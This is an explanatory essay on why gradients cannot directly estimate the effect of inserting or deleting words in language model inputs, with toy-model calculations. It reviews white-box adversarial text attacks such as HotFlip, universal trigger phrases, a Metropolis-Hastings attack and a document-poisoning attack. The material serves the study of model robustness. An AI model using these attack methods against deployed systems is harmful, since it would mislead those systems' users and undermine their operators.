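# Why insertions and deletions in text have no exact gradient, and how approximations mislead

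## How a model's loss is differentiated with respect to a word

A language model turns text into numbers and computes a prediction from them, such as the next word, the mood of a film review or the English version of a French sentence. People who test these models often look for the small change to a text that would do the most damage to the prediction. Running the model on every possible change takes too long, so they use the gradient, a quantity from calculus that measures how fast the model's error changes as its input numbers shift slightly. When the change swaps one word for another, the gradient gives a quick estimate of the effect. The effect of adding or removing a word is harder to estimate, because calculus works with small steps and there are none between a sentence of five words and a sentence of six.

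### From a word to a gradient

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which can be whole words, fragments of words or single characters, and gives each one an integer from a fixed list called the vocabulary. *Deep learning for pedestrians* (Boué, 2025), a tutorial that works through the calculus of a small language model by hand, explains that this integer only identifies the token and carries no meaning. Tokens 412 and 413 are therefore not necessarily more alike than tokens 412 and 9.

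The model therefore converts the token's label into a one-hot vector, a row as long as the vocabulary with a 1 in the token's place and 0 everywhere else. It multiplies this vector by a table that holds one row of trained numbers per token, and the product is that token's row. This row is called the embedding, and the model uses it to represent the word. Everything after it is ordinary arithmetic. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, much of that arithmetic is attention, in which each token collects information from the others as a weighted average, with weights that add up to 1.

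The last step computes the loss, a number that increases as the output gets further from the correct one. The loss is usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.105, and 0.1 gives 2.303.

The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes with each input number. For a sentence of 20 words with 512 numbers per word, it has 10,240 entries, and the 512 for the word at position i make up dL/de_i. Training rarely needs these entries. Boué notes that the calculation normally stops at the embedding table because the text is fixed data, and that people continue it back to the input for purposes such as attacks or finding which words drove a prediction.

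### Edits and attackers

A substitution replaces one token in a text, an insertion adds one and a deletion removes one. The edit distance between two texts, also called the Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of these edits needed to turn one into the other. If each letter is a token, the distance between "kitten" and "sitting" is 3, because it takes two substitutions (k to s and e to i) and one insertion (g at the end). Only substitution preserves a text's length, so substitutions alone can't turn "cot" into "coat".

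Gradient attacks are easier to set up on image classifiers than on text, because a pixel's value can be changed slightly. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018) lists two difficulties with text. It is unclear how to measure the distance between two sentences, and one cannot compute a gradient with respect to a discrete input. Computing the gradient with respect to the embeddings instead only partly solves the second problem, because a slightly shifted embedding will usually match no word.

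A white-box attack, as the term is used here, uses a model's parameters and gradients to search for inputs that make the model err. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines the term more broadly, as an attack with full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and gives testing against worst-case adversaries as the main reason to study such attacks. A black-box attacker has little or no such knowledge and can at most submit texts and see the outputs. Black-box attackers can still use gradients, as in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (2020), where they compute them on an imitation of the translation system.

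In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) used a white-box search to look for short phrases that would mislead a model whatever text followed them. One target was a model that judges whether a second sentence follows from a first. With the word "nobody" in front of the second sentence, the model labelled 99.43% of the pairs where the second sentence did follow as contradictions.

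### The estimate for a substitution

Suppose we replace the word at position i and keep every other word fixed. The loss then depends only on e_i, the embedding at that position. If e_i changes by a small vector d, the loss changes by d · dL/de_i plus a remainder that shrinks with the square of d's length. The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products.

A substitution is a displacement too. It carries the embedding from e(old) to e(new), so d = e(new) − e(old). Dropping the remainder leaves the first-order estimate:

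estimated change in loss = (e(new) − e(old)) · dL/de_i

Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) use the estimate in this form to attack translation systems in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, and Wallace and colleagues use it to pick the tokens of their trigger phrases. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea in an attack on classifiers that read text character by character. It differentiates with respect to the one-hot vectors, which gives the same estimate because the derivative for a vocabulary entry is the dot product of its embedding with dL/de_i, and the estimate is the new token's derivative minus the old token's.

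An attacker who wants any mistake picks the substitution with the largest estimated rise in the loss for the correct answer. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer computes the loss for that answer instead and picks the substitution with the largest estimated fall. The formula also has uses outside attacks. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) applies it to a reward model, which grades another model's text, to estimate how much each token contributed to the grade. The displacement in this case is between the token's embedding and a reference embedding.

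### Why one backward pass is enough

The exact loss change is found by running the model on both sentences and subtracting one loss from the other, which takes one run, or forward pass, for every candidate. Michel and colleagues' word-based translation models have a vocabulary of 40,000 words, so a 20-word sentence has 20 × 39,999 = 799,980 possible one-word substitutions, each needing its own run. *CamoDocs* (2026), an attack that plants doctored documents where a language model will retrieve them, would need one forward pass per vocabulary entry to test a single position at each step of its search, so it uses the estimate instead.

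The estimate replaces all those runs with one forward pass, one backward pass and some multiplication. The backward pass starts at the loss and works back through every elementary operation of the model, applying the chain rule and reusing intermediate results. Because the loss is a single number, one backward pass gives its derivative with respect to every input, whereas nudging the inputs one at a time would take an extra run for each of the 10,240 numbers. *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) puts the overhead of such methods at a small constant factor.

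The gradient dL/de_i doesn't depend on the replacement word, so the same gradient serves for every candidate. Stacking the 20 gradients into a table of 20 rows and 512 columns and multiplying it by the embedding table gives a table of 20 rows and 40,000 columns, with one score for each word in each position. Subtracting the current word's score from its row gives all the estimates. The subtraction doesn't change the ranking within a row, which is why *CamoDocs* drops it, but it can change the ranking across rows. The product takes about 410 million multiplications. Michel and colleagues note that this is no more computation than the model needs to compute its own output scores, and Wallace and colleagues found that it took less than a forward pass for every model they considered. *Make Text Unlearnable* (2023) has the opposite aim to an attack. It looks for the one-word change that most lowers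 the loss in training, so that a model has little left to learn from a person's text, and it also scores all positions and words with one matrix multiplication.

The saving applies only to one substitution at a time. There are far more possible pairs of substitutions than single ones, and the effect of a pair need not equal the sum of the two separate effects. Michel and colleagues note that covering several substitutions at once would require an exhaustive search, and that earlier work had found it good enough to search greedily, making the best single change and then repeating.

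### An exact derivative and an inexact forecast

The gradient is exact. Baydin and colleagues stress that automatic differentiation, the family of methods that includes the backward pass, computes derivatives to machine precision, with no approximating step size. But the loss change predicted from the gradient is only an estimate, and it can be badly wrong even when every entry of the gradient is right. In *How to Look Inside the Black Box*, Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues (2026) use the term "local information" for the function's value and gradient that a method gets back when it submits a point.

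We can see the difference in a toy model. Each word is a single number e with weight exp(e), and the loss is the weighted average of the numbers in the sentence. This is a crude version of attention in which the same number serves as both the information and the score that sets its weight. Unlike cross-entropy, this loss can be negative, but that doesn't affect anything below. In the sentence (0, 1), the weights are 1 and 2.718, or 0.269 and 0.731 as shares of the total, so the loss is 0.269 × 0 + 0.731 × 1 = 0.731.

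The derivative for a word with share p is p × (1 + e − L), where e is the word's number and L is the weighted average. Raising e lifts the average directly, at the rate p. It also shifts weight towards the word, which changes the average at the rate p × (e − L), raising it if the word is above the average and lowering it if the word is below. For the word with number 1, the two parts are 0.731 and 0.197, which add up to 0.928. For the word with number 0, they are 0.269 and −0.197, which add up to 0.072.

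With a vocabulary of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, the sentence has eight possible substitutions:

| Replacement | New sentence | First-order estimate | Exact loss change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 by 2 | (0, 2) | +0.928 | +1.031 |
| 1 by 0 | (0, 0) | −0.928 | −0.731 |
| 1 by −1 | (0, −1) | −1.855 | −1.000 |
| 1 by −2 | (0, −2) | −2.783 | −0.969 |
| 0 by 2 | (2, 1) | +0.145 | +1.000 |
| 0 by 1 | (1, 1) | +0.072 | +0.269 |
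| 0 by −1 | (−1, 1) | −0.072 | +0.031 |
| 0 by −2 | (−2, 1) | −0.145 | +0.127 |

Replacing 1 by 2 gives an estimated change in loss that is about a tenth too small. The estimate is much worse for replacing 1 by −2, where the predicted fall of 2.783 is almost three times the real one. A fall that large is impossible. With 0 as the other word, no second number, in the vocabulary or out of it, can lower the loss by more than 1.010, because a very low number also gets a very low weight and hardly counts in the average. The estimate follows a straight line, while the true curve flattens out and turns back up.

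The last two rows are worse because the predicted change in loss has the wrong sign. At the word 0, the two parts of the derivative nearly cancel, and a tiny step down lowers the loss slightly. But a whole step down to −1 shifts so much weight to the other word that the loss rises.

The derivative itself is correct. Moving the second number from 1 to 1.01 gives an estimated change of 0.00928 and a true change of 0.00929. Moving it to 1.1 gives 0.0928 and 0.0942. A step ten times as long makes the error about a hundred times as large, as the dropped remainder would suggest. But no word lies at 1.01 or 1.1. The nearest words to 1 are at 0 and 2, a full unit away. In a real model, a substitution also jumps from one fixed point of the embedding space to another.

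Attackers have two common remedies. One is to use the estimate only to shortlist candidates, then run the model on each of them. *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* calls the approximation imperfect, and it tests the 50 best-scoring tokens at each position this way to find the best one. In the toy model, someone trying to lower the loss would replace 1 with −2 based on the estimate alone, but running the model on the two best-scoring candidates shows that −1 is slightly better. This method fails when the best substitution scores too low to make the shortlist, and re-testing the shortlisted tokens can't reveal that.

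The other remedy is to stay close to the original word. Michel and colleagues tried allowing only the 10 nearest neighbours of a word in the embedding space. They mainly wanted to preserve the meaning of the sentence, but they add that a short step also makes the first-order assumption more likely to hold. The toy example is consistent with this. For the second word, the estimate is off by 0.103 and 0.197 at the two neighbours, and by 0.855 and 1.814 at the words further out. However, the restriction can exclude the most damaging word, which may be a distant one. On their word-based French-to-English transformer, the unrestricted attack cut the translation score by 24.68% and the restricted one by 18.59%. These percentages don't show how accurate the estimates were, which for embeddings of several hundred dimensions can only be determined by comparing them with the exact change in loss.

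## Why inserting a word and then differentiating gives the wrong gradient

An attacker can use a gradient to estimate the effect of a substitution, though the estimate can be poor. A word the attacker has not yet inserted has no position in the sentence, so the backward pass computes no gradient for it. The obvious workaround is to insert a placeholder word. The attacker runs the model on the longer sentence, takes the gradient with respect to the placeholder's embedding, and uses the substitution formula to score every word in the vocabulary as a replacement.

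Two-step insertion predates this use of it. *CGMH* (Miao, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that writes sentences by making random edits and accepting or rejecting each one. To insert a word, it adds a placeholder token and then draws a real word to replace it. This is harmless because the placeholder only marks the gap, and the program computes probabilities only for sentences with a real word there. Text generators still insert this way. The model in *Beyond Replacement* (2026) can mark a position for an insertion, and the program then adds a blank there for the model to fill in a later round.

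Differentiating at the placeholder is riskier. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues considered doing this in *Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages* (2019) and decided against it. Their Metropolis-Hastings attack (MHA) adapts CGMH to look for fluent sentences that a text classifier gets wrong. They write that the gradient at the intermediate sentence is easy to compute, "but it is not the actual gradient", which they say is hard to compute because the step from the original sentence to the intermediate one is discrete.

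### The case against the intermediate gradient

Zhang and colleagues spend only a few lines on this point, but the argument for it is strong. A gradient describes how the loss behaves close to the input at which we compute it, and the sentence with the inserted word isn't close to the original. The model has processed an extra word along with the others, and if it uses attention, it now divides its attention weights among the original words and the new one.

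In MHA the extra word would also be random, so the gradient wouldn't depend on the insertion alone. A different draw would give a different intermediate sentence, and so a different gradient, even if the original sentence, the gap and the word finally inserted stayed the same.

The gradient also predicts the effect of a different edit, replacing the random word with another word. The attacker wants to know how much adding the new word to the original sentence changes the loss, but the calculation never uses the original sentence's loss.

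The gradient is still the exact derivative of the longer sentence's loss with respect to the placeholder's embedding, so it is the right one to use for replacing a word in that sentence.

Zhang and colleagues write the gradient they want as the derivative of the original sentence's loss with respect to the new word, which doesn't occur in that sentence. This derivative either doesn't exist or, if we treat the loss as a function of the absent word, is zero for every word in the vocabulary. "Hard to compute" is therefore too mild a description, since more computing power would not help in either case.

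### A separate function for each length

If each word is represented by 512 numbers, a five-word sentence is a list of 2,560 numbers and a six-word sentence is a list of 3,072. A model that accepts both is mathematically a different function for each length. *On Transferring Transferability* (Levin, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes such models as a single set of parameters that defines a sequence of functions, one for each input size. *Beyond Masks* (2026), which presents a language model that learns by deleting and reinserting tokens, similarly defines the set of all texts as a union of separate sets, one per length.

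For a substitution, we can draw a straight line from the old word to the new one:

e(t) = e(old) + t × (e(new) − e(old)), with t running from 0 to 1

When one word replaces another, the model accepts every point on the line between their embeddings, even though there are no words between the two ends. The first-order estimate is the slope of the loss at the original word (t = 0), extended to the replacement (t = 1). An insertion has no such line because it changes the length of the input. With 512 numbers per word, a five-word sentence is a list of 2,560 numbers and a six-word sentence is a list of 3,072. We can't subtract one list from the other, and we can't evaluate the model on a sentence of five and a half words.

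We can create a line by declaring that some longer input counts as the same as the shorter one. Levin and colleagues develop a general theory of such declarations for models that take sets, graphs and point clouds as input. Two of their basic examples are padding the shorter list with zeros and repeating each of its entries the same number of times. *Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (2026), which builds on this theory, stresses that the maps between sizes "declare which objects of different sizes are equivalent". Levin and colleagues call a model compatible with a declaration if it gives matching outputs for inputs that the declaration treats as equivalent.

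We can try both declarations on the toy model, in which the loss is the average of the words' numbers e, each weighted by exp(e). Padding the sentence (0, 1) to (0, 1, 0) changes the loss from 0.731 to 0.576, so the toy model isn't compatible with padding. In this vocabulary 0 is a word like any other, and padding with it is the same as inserting it as a placeholder.

In the toy model, the sentence (0, 0, 1, 1) has the same loss as (0, 1), because doubling every weight leaves the average unchanged. This lets us draw a straight line from (0, 1) to the three-word sentence (0, 1, 2). We stretch both to six entries, as (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2), so that we can subtract them. At the first stretched sentence, the derivative is 0.024 for each 0 and 0.309 for each 1. One 0 and two 1s have to rise by 1, so the estimated change in loss is 0.024 + 2 × 0.309 = +0.643. The exact change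 is +0.844.

The estimate changes sign if we insert the 2 at the front of the sentence instead, even though this makes no difference to the toy model's loss. The stretched target is then (2, 2, 0, 0, 1, 1), so two 0s have to rise by 2 and a 1 has to fall by 1, and the estimate becomes 4 × 0.024 − 0.309 = −0.213. The sign changes because we matched up the entries differently.

When a model ignores order, the theory lets us rearrange the entries into the closest match, which brings back the +0.643. A language model doesn't ignore order, and it will process a sentence differently if each word is repeated three times. Levin and colleagues list this among the limits of their work and leave open how to compare natural language inputs of different lengths.

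The derivative for an insertion is undefined until someone chooses a path from the original sentence to the longer one. One choice is to insert a placeholder and start from there, which assumes that the placeholder doesn't change the loss. When it does, the gradient is wrong for the original sentence. Using a blank token that the model has learned to ignore makes the assumption roughly true. Another choice is a gate, which supplies a path by varying a token's degree of presence between 0 and 1.

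### Splitting the loss change in two

We can write down exactly what the placeholder method leaves out. Let x be the original sentence, x* the intermediate sentence with the placeholder, and x′ the sentence with the final word in the same place. For any placeholder,

L(x′) − L(x) = [L(x*) − L(x)] + [L(x′) − L(x*)]

The first bracket is the placeholder effect, the change in loss from inserting the placeholder. The second is the replacement change, the change in loss from replacing the placeholder with the final word. The gradient at x* gives a first-order estimate of the replacement change but does not account for the placeholder effect. For example, if we insert "the" as a placeholder and then keep it as the final word, the estimated change is exactly zero, however much inserting "the" changed the loss.

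In the toy model the placeholder effect has a simple form. If the placeholder has number z and takes a share p of the total weight, the old words keep a share 1 − p, so the new loss is (1 − p) × L + p × z, where L is the old loss. Subtracting L gives

placeholder effect = p × (z − L)

Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, derived much the same expression for inserting strings of meaningless tokens, such as slashes, into the input of real language models. In the first layer, the attention output for each original token was approximately the old output multiplied by a constant, plus a shift from the new tokens. The constant corresponds to 1 − p in the toy model and the shift to p × z.

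In the sentence (0, 1), the placeholder 0 has a share of 0.212, so the placeholder effect is 0.212 × (0 − 0.731) = −0.155. The placeholder −2 is further below the average but has a share of only 0.035, which gives −0.096. The placeholder 2 has a share of 0.665, which gives +0.844. These are also the exact changes from inserting 0, −2 and 2 as final words.

The gradient at a placeholder is p × (1 + z − L*), where L* is the loss of the intermediate sentence. This gradient is −0.057 at the placeholder −2, +0.090 at 0 and +0.948 at 2. The table shows the results of using each gradient to predict the other two words.

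| Placeholder | Placeholder effect | Final word | Estimated replacement change | Exact replacement change | Exact change for the insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.096 | 0 | −0.115 | −0.059 | −0.155 |
| −2 | −0.096 | 2 | −0.230 | +0.940 | +0.844 |
| 0 | −0.155 | −2 | −0.180 | +0.059 | −0.096 |
| 0 | −0.155 | 2 | +0.180 | +0.999 | +0.844 |
| 2 | +0.844 | −2 | −3.791 | −0.940 | −0.096 |
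| 2 | +0.844 | 0 | −1.896 | −0.999 | −0.155 |

With −2 as the placeholder, the estimate predicts that the word 2 will lower the loss more than any other word in the vocabulary, but 2 raises it most. With 0 as the placeholder, the estimate for −2 is negative, but replacing 0 with −2 raises the loss by 0.059. The whole insertion does lower the loss, as the estimate predicts, but only because inserting the placeholder lowers it by more than 0.059, an effect the estimate ignores. With 2 as the placeholder, the estimates predict that −2 will lower the loss much more than 0 will, but inserting 0 lowers it more.

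All of these errors are in the estimated change in loss from replacing the placeholder. They occur because the estimate is linear and the loss is not, as with the substitutions in the previous section. The estimate also omits the effect of inserting the placeholder itself, and that error would remain even if the gradient gave the exact change for every replacement.

In the toy model, inserting a placeholder equal to the sentence's current average leaves the loss unchanged. For (0, 1), that average is 0.731. The gradient at this placeholder is +0.358, and the estimates for inserting −2, 0 and 2 are −0.979, −0.262 and +0.455. All three have the right sign, but −2 and 0 are still in the wrong order. A placeholder of 0.731 also has no effect only on sentences with that average. Inserting it into (1, 1) lowers the loss by 0.074.

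A placeholder with a very low number has almost no effect in any ordinary sentence, because it gets almost no weight. Inserting −10 into (0, 1) changes the loss by −0.00013. But the gradient also shrinks, to −0.00012, so it gives little information about the effect of a word that gets more weight. For the word 2, the estimated change is −0.0014, while the exact change is +0.844.

### When the missing part matters

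For a given gap and placeholder, the effect of inserting the placeholder is the same whichever word then replaces it. Adding the same number to every candidate's score doesn't change their order, so an attacker who has already chosen where to insert can ignore the placeholder effect when choosing a word. The ranking can still be wrong, but only because the replacement estimates are inexact.

Wallace and colleagues used placeholders this way to search for trigger phrases. They chose by hand the phrase's length and whether it went at the front or end of the text, filled it with copies of "the", and then replaced the words one after another. They used the gradient to shortlist replacements and the model's actual loss to choose between them. They then repeated the search from the improved phrase, so the original placeholders were soon replaced. More elaborate starting phrases did about as well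 as repeating "the", which suggests that the choice of placeholder mattered little in that search. Length mattered far more. On positive film reviews, accuracy fell from 86.2% to 46% with a one-word trigger, 29.1% with three words and 13% with ten. They could not have learned this from a gradient at "the", because each length starts from a different intermediate sentence.

*Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection* (2022) uses the same procedure on a classifier that detects unfair clauses in terms of service. It too varies the number of words (three, five or eight) and their position (beginning, middle or end) across separate experiments.

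*Variational Learning for Insertion-based Generation* (2026), on models that write by insertion, separates the decisions of where to insert, what to insert and when to stop. The gradient at a single placeholder helps choose what to insert. Using it to decide where to insert, or whether to insert at all, can mislead an attacker because the scores leave out the effect of adding the placeholder itself, which varies by position.

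The toy model ignores word order, so comparing positions requires a separate example with made-up numbers. Suppose inserting a placeholder lowers the loss by 0.5 at the start of a sentence and leaves it unchanged at the end, and the best replacement then adds 0.4 at the start and 0.2 at the end. Someone who wants to raise the loss and looks only at the replacement changes will insert at the start, which lowers the loss by 0.1 overall, whereas inserting at the end would raise it by 0.2.

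In the toy model, ignoring the placeholder's effect leads an attacker to choose the wrong kind of edit, even if they know every replacement change exactly. Substituting −2 for the 0 in the original sentence raises the loss by 0.127. Inserting 1 raises it by only 0.114, because adding the placeholder 0 lowers the loss by 0.155 and replacing that placeholder with 1 raises it by 0.269. An attacker who counts only the 0.269 would rate the insertion about twice as good as the substitution.

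The decision whether to insert can go wrong in the same way. Inserting a 1 raises the loss by 0.114. But with 2 as the placeholder, replacing it with 1 lowers the loss by 0.731, and the gradient predicts a fall of 0.948. Anyone who took either figure for the effect of the insertion would wrongly conclude that adding a 1 lowers the loss.

The placeholder effect takes little computation to recover. The forward pass at x* already computes L(x*), so the attacker only has to subtract L(x) and add the difference to the estimate. Insertions do need more passes than substitutions, however. One backward pass covers substitutions at every position of a sentence, but each gap needs its own intermediate sentence, so a 20-word sentence needs 21 forward passes and 21 backward passes. This is still far fewer than the 840,000 runs needed to try 40,000 words in every gap.

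In the toy model, this repair makes scores from different gaps and different edits comparable, but it doesn't make them accurate. With 0 as the placeholder, the repaired estimate for inserting 2 is −0.155 + 0.180 = +0.025, which has the right sign but is far below the exact value of +0.844. With −2 as the placeholder, the repaired estimate is −0.326, which still has the wrong sign.

### How large the placeholder effect is in real models

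Experiments by Shi and colleagues suggest that the omission matters, because placeholders can change a real model's output substantially. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model trained for mathematics, scored 72.4% on a set of 500 problems. Shi and colleagues then inserted long strings of slashes into the prompt. The score rose to 75.0% when the slashes were between the general instructions and the question, but fell to 69.6% when they were before the instructions and to 51.2% when they were at random positions. It fell to zero when they were at the end of the prompt, because the model only repeated the slashes.

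The choice of token also mattered. With question marks instead of slashes, the same model scored 69.6%, below its score with nothing inserted. DeepSeek-Math-7B scored higher with either token than with nothing inserted, and highest with question marks. Shi and colleagues measured accuracy and inserted strings of up to 70 tokens, so the effect sizes don't carry over to the change in loss from a single placeholder. But their results do show that meaningless tokens can help or harm depending on which token is inserted and where, which is when comparing positions by the gradient alone goes wrong.

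A related problem arises when people explain a model's predictions, because they often measure a word's importance by replacing it with a placeholder and recording how the prediction changes. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, study how such replacements skew predictions. In their opening example, a classifier that correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan switches to "healthy" when irrelevant parts of the image are blacked out, although the tumour is still visible. For text, they replaced words in medical questions with a made-up string and put the questions to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

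Their remedy is to leave the model unchanged and fit a simple linear correction to its outputs. In many of their tests, this did as well as methods that need much more computation, so at least part of the distortion seems to be a regular shift that can be undone afterwards. The correction worked better when they fitted a separate one for each proportion of replaced words. The shift therefore depends on how many placeholders there are, and a correction fitted for one number may not suit another.

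A deletion reverses these steps, first replacing the word with a placeholder and then removing the placeholder. The gradient can estimate the effect of the replacement, which is a substitution, but not of the removal. For example, deleting the 0 from (0, 1) leaves a single 1 and raises the loss by 0.269. Replacing the 0 with the placeholder −2 raises the loss by 0.127, and removing the −2 raises it by another 0.142. The gradient predicts that the replacement will lower the loss by 0.145, and it gives no estimate for the removal.

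Several studies have compared hiding a word with deleting it. In *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026), blocking all attention to and from words such as "the" and "of" harmed models' grammatical judgements less than deleting these words did. The blocked words still held their places in the sentence, and the models evidently used this positional information.

*Reliability-Aware Multimodal Sentiment Prediction Under Local Modality Missingness* (2026) reports a similar test on a model that judges the sentiment of speech from text, sound and video. For each utterance, the experimenters found the word whose masking most affected the classification, then compared masking that word with deleting it. Agreement between the two was moderate for sentiment strength but weak for class probabilities.

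The largest gap comes from *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026), which measures how much one text helps a language model predict another. For 325 sets of texts, the experimenters compared leaving out the irrelevant text with keeping it in place and blocking attention to it. Blocking inflated the measurements by 5.5 to 5.9 bits per token. One quantity was 6.680 bits with blocking and 0.836 with the text left out. The authors note that blocking would have reversed one of their main findings. They attribute the inflation to the blocked tokens, which received no attention but still shifted the positions of the tokens after them.

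### What the Metropolis-Hastings attack did

Metropolis-Hastings sampling is a decades-old method for drawing samples from a distribution by making small random changes. MHA applies it to sentences. It favours sentences that a language model finds probable and to which the classifier gives a high probability of a particular wrong label, and it scores a sentence by the product π of these two probabilities. At each step it proposes an edited sentence x′ and accepts it with probability

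min(1, [π(x′) × g(x | x′)] / [π(x) × g(x′ | x)])

where g(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ from x, and g(x | x′) is the probability of proposing the way back.

The black-box version goes through the sentence word by word and replaces, inserts or deletes with fixed probabilities. For a replacement, it uses two language models to score how well each word in the vocabulary fits the text before and after, and keeps the best 30. It then runs the classifier on the 30 resulting sentences and draws one with probability proportional to π. For an insertion, it adds a random word and then replaces it in the same way. For a deletion, it removes the word.

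The gradient-guided version picks the 30 candidates differently. It multiplies each word's score by the cosine similarity between e(old) − e(new) and the gradient of the loss for the wrong label. The cosine similarity is the dot product divided by the lengths of both vectors. It is positive when the first-order estimate predicts that the new word will make the wrong label more probable.

Zhang and colleagues tested both versions before transformers took over text classification. On IMDB, a collection of film reviews, they attacked a single-layer LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word and keeps a running summary. On SNLI, in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, they attacked BiDAF, an attention model originally designed for answering questions. They used 1,000 reviews and 500 sentence pairs that the models had classified correctly.

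| Data | Version | Success | Classifier calls | Accepted proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Black-box | 98.7% | 1372.1 | 17.9% |
| IMDB | Gradient-guided | 99.9% | 748.2 | 34.4% |
| SNLI | Black-box | 86.6% | 681.7 | 9.7% |
| SNLI | Gradient-guided | 88.6% | 525.0 | 13.3% |

The gradient-guided version needed 45% fewer calls on IMDB and 23% fewer on SNLI. GPT-2, a separate language model, also assigned its sentences higher probability, but human readers ranked them less fluent than those of the black-box version.

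Zhang and colleagues credit the gradient with the saved calls, but they also say that insertion and deletion "are excluded" from the gradient-guided version, so the gradient may not be the only difference between the two versions. MHA descends from a program by Miao and colleagues, in whose derivation the acceptance ratio for replacements is approximately 1. The program therefore accepts nearly all replacements, whereas it can reject insertions and deletions. Dropping those two edits could raise the acceptance rate and save calls even without the gradient. It could also have lost the attack some successes that required an insertion. Zhang and colleagues don't report a run of the black-box version with substitutions alone, which would have separated the effects of the two changes.

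They also never measure how wrong the intermediate gradient is. That would have required comparing its estimates with the exact loss changes for some insertions, or letting the gradient-guided version use it to insert words and counting the calls. Their calculus argument against it is good, but it doesn't show how often the gradient would have misled their search.

It is also unclear how they excluded insertion and deletion. They write that the versions differ only in how they pick candidates, and a little later that insertion and deletion are excluded. Perhaps they set the probabilities of these edits to zero, which would be a second difference. Or perhaps the gradient-guided version still inserted and deleted words, but picked its candidates for insertion without the gradient. The body of the paper doesn't list the probabilities and refers to an appendix for detailed settings. The sample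 sentences from both versions have as many words as the originals, so they don't show which explanation is right.

The stated reason for excluding both edits fits insertion better than deletion. A deletion has no candidate words to choose between, so MHA needs no gradient to propose one. The acceptance formula is a better reason to exclude deletion. If the program can't insert words, it has zero probability of proposing the edit that would reverse a deletion, so it must reject every deletion.

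The drawback is that the program can no longer change the length of a sentence. Miao and colleagues had added insertion and deletion to their sampler so that it could do this and, in principle, turn any sentence into any other. *Frauds Bargain Attack* (2023), a later Metropolis-Hastings attack, tested different mixtures of substitutions, insertions and deletions. A higher share of substitutions gave better-written sentences, but the experimenters still concluded that an attack should use all three.

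Excluding insertion may also have been an unnecessary precaution in MHA. The program takes the words in turn, so it never uses the gradient to compare positions. It chooses between kinds of edit with fixed probabilities and runs the classifier to decide whether to keep an edit. The intermediate gradient would only have helped to pick 30 words for one gap, and since those words would all replace the same placeholder, leaving out the placeholder's effect does no harm.

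The random placeholder could still distort the ranking in two ways. Its position in the embedding space affects the ranking because cosine similarity divides by the distance between the placeholder and the candidate. With a plain dot product and the same gradient, its position wouldn't matter. A bad draw can also make the gradient itself misleading. In the toy model, the placeholder −2 puts the word that raises the loss most last in the ranking, so that word may never reach the shortlist. An LSTM may be especially prone to this. *On Sensitivity of Deep Learning Based Text Classification Algorithms* (2022) found that adding tokens to the input lowered the accuracy of an LSTM classifier more than that of a convolutional network or of BERT, an early transformer.

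## Treating an insertion or deletion as a row of character substitutions

HotFlip, the 2017 attack that introduced the substitution estimate, also scores insertions and deletions, without needing a placeholder. It works on classifiers that read text character by character and store each word in a row of n slots, filling any unused slots with a padding symbol. Ebrahimi and colleagues assume that at least one slot is always empty. Inserting a character then shifts the later ones one slot to the right, and deleting one shifts them one slot to the left, but the row keeps its length, so either edit is a series of character substitutions.

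One of their examples deletes the first letter of "lowered":

| Slot | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | l | o | w | e | r | e | d | padding |
| After | o | w | e | r | e | d | padding | padding |

Seven slots change, so the deletion counts as seven substitutions. Inserting an exclamation mark into "past" to make "pas!t" takes two substitutions, because "!" replaces "t" in slot 4 and "t" replaces the padding in slot 5.

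### The summed formula

Let a(k) be the character in slot k, and let g(k, c) be the derivative of the loss with respect to the entry for character c in that slot's one-hot vector. The estimate for putting a new character b in slot j is g(j, b) − g(j, a(j)), as for any substitution. For inserting b at slot j, the shifted characters add a term each:

insertion estimate = g(j, b) − g(j, a(j)) + the sum, for k from j + 1 to n, of [g(k, a(k−1)) − g(k, a(k))]

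For "pas!t" this comes to [g(4, !) − g(4, t)] + [g(5, t) − g(5, padding)]. Ebrahimi (2018), in *Robustness of Neural Networks for Discrete Input*, a doctoral dissertation that extends the HotFlip work, also writes out the formula for a deletion:

deletion estimate = the sum, for k from j to n − 1, of [g(k, a(k+1)) − g(k, a(k))]

Ebrahimi and colleagues then divide the estimate by √(2N), where N is the number of substitutions. Each substitution changes one entry of the one-hot input from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, so the whole edit is a vector with 2N nonzero entries of size 1 and a length of √(2N). The divisor is 1.41 for an ordinary substitution, 2 for "pas!t" and 3.74 for "owered". A letter that moves into a slot already holding the same letter changes nothing, so deleting the "b" from "ball" takes three substitutions instead of four.

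As with substitutions, one forward and one backward pass give every derivative in these formulas, so HotFlip doesn't need the placeholder method's separate passes for each gap. The sums do take extra arithmetic, and Ebrahimi and colleagues left insertions and deletions out of their adversarial training because they took n times longer to generate. Keeping a running total from the end of each word would avoid most of the extra arithmetic, since neighbouring positions share almost all their terms.

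### A real derivative of the right sentence

The objection to the intermediate gradient doesn't apply to HotFlip, because the classifier's input is the padded row. The calculation therefore starts from the original text and its loss, and there is no placeholder effect to leave out. As with a substitution, a straight line connects the two versions of the word, and the summed formula gives the exact slope of the loss along that line at the original word.

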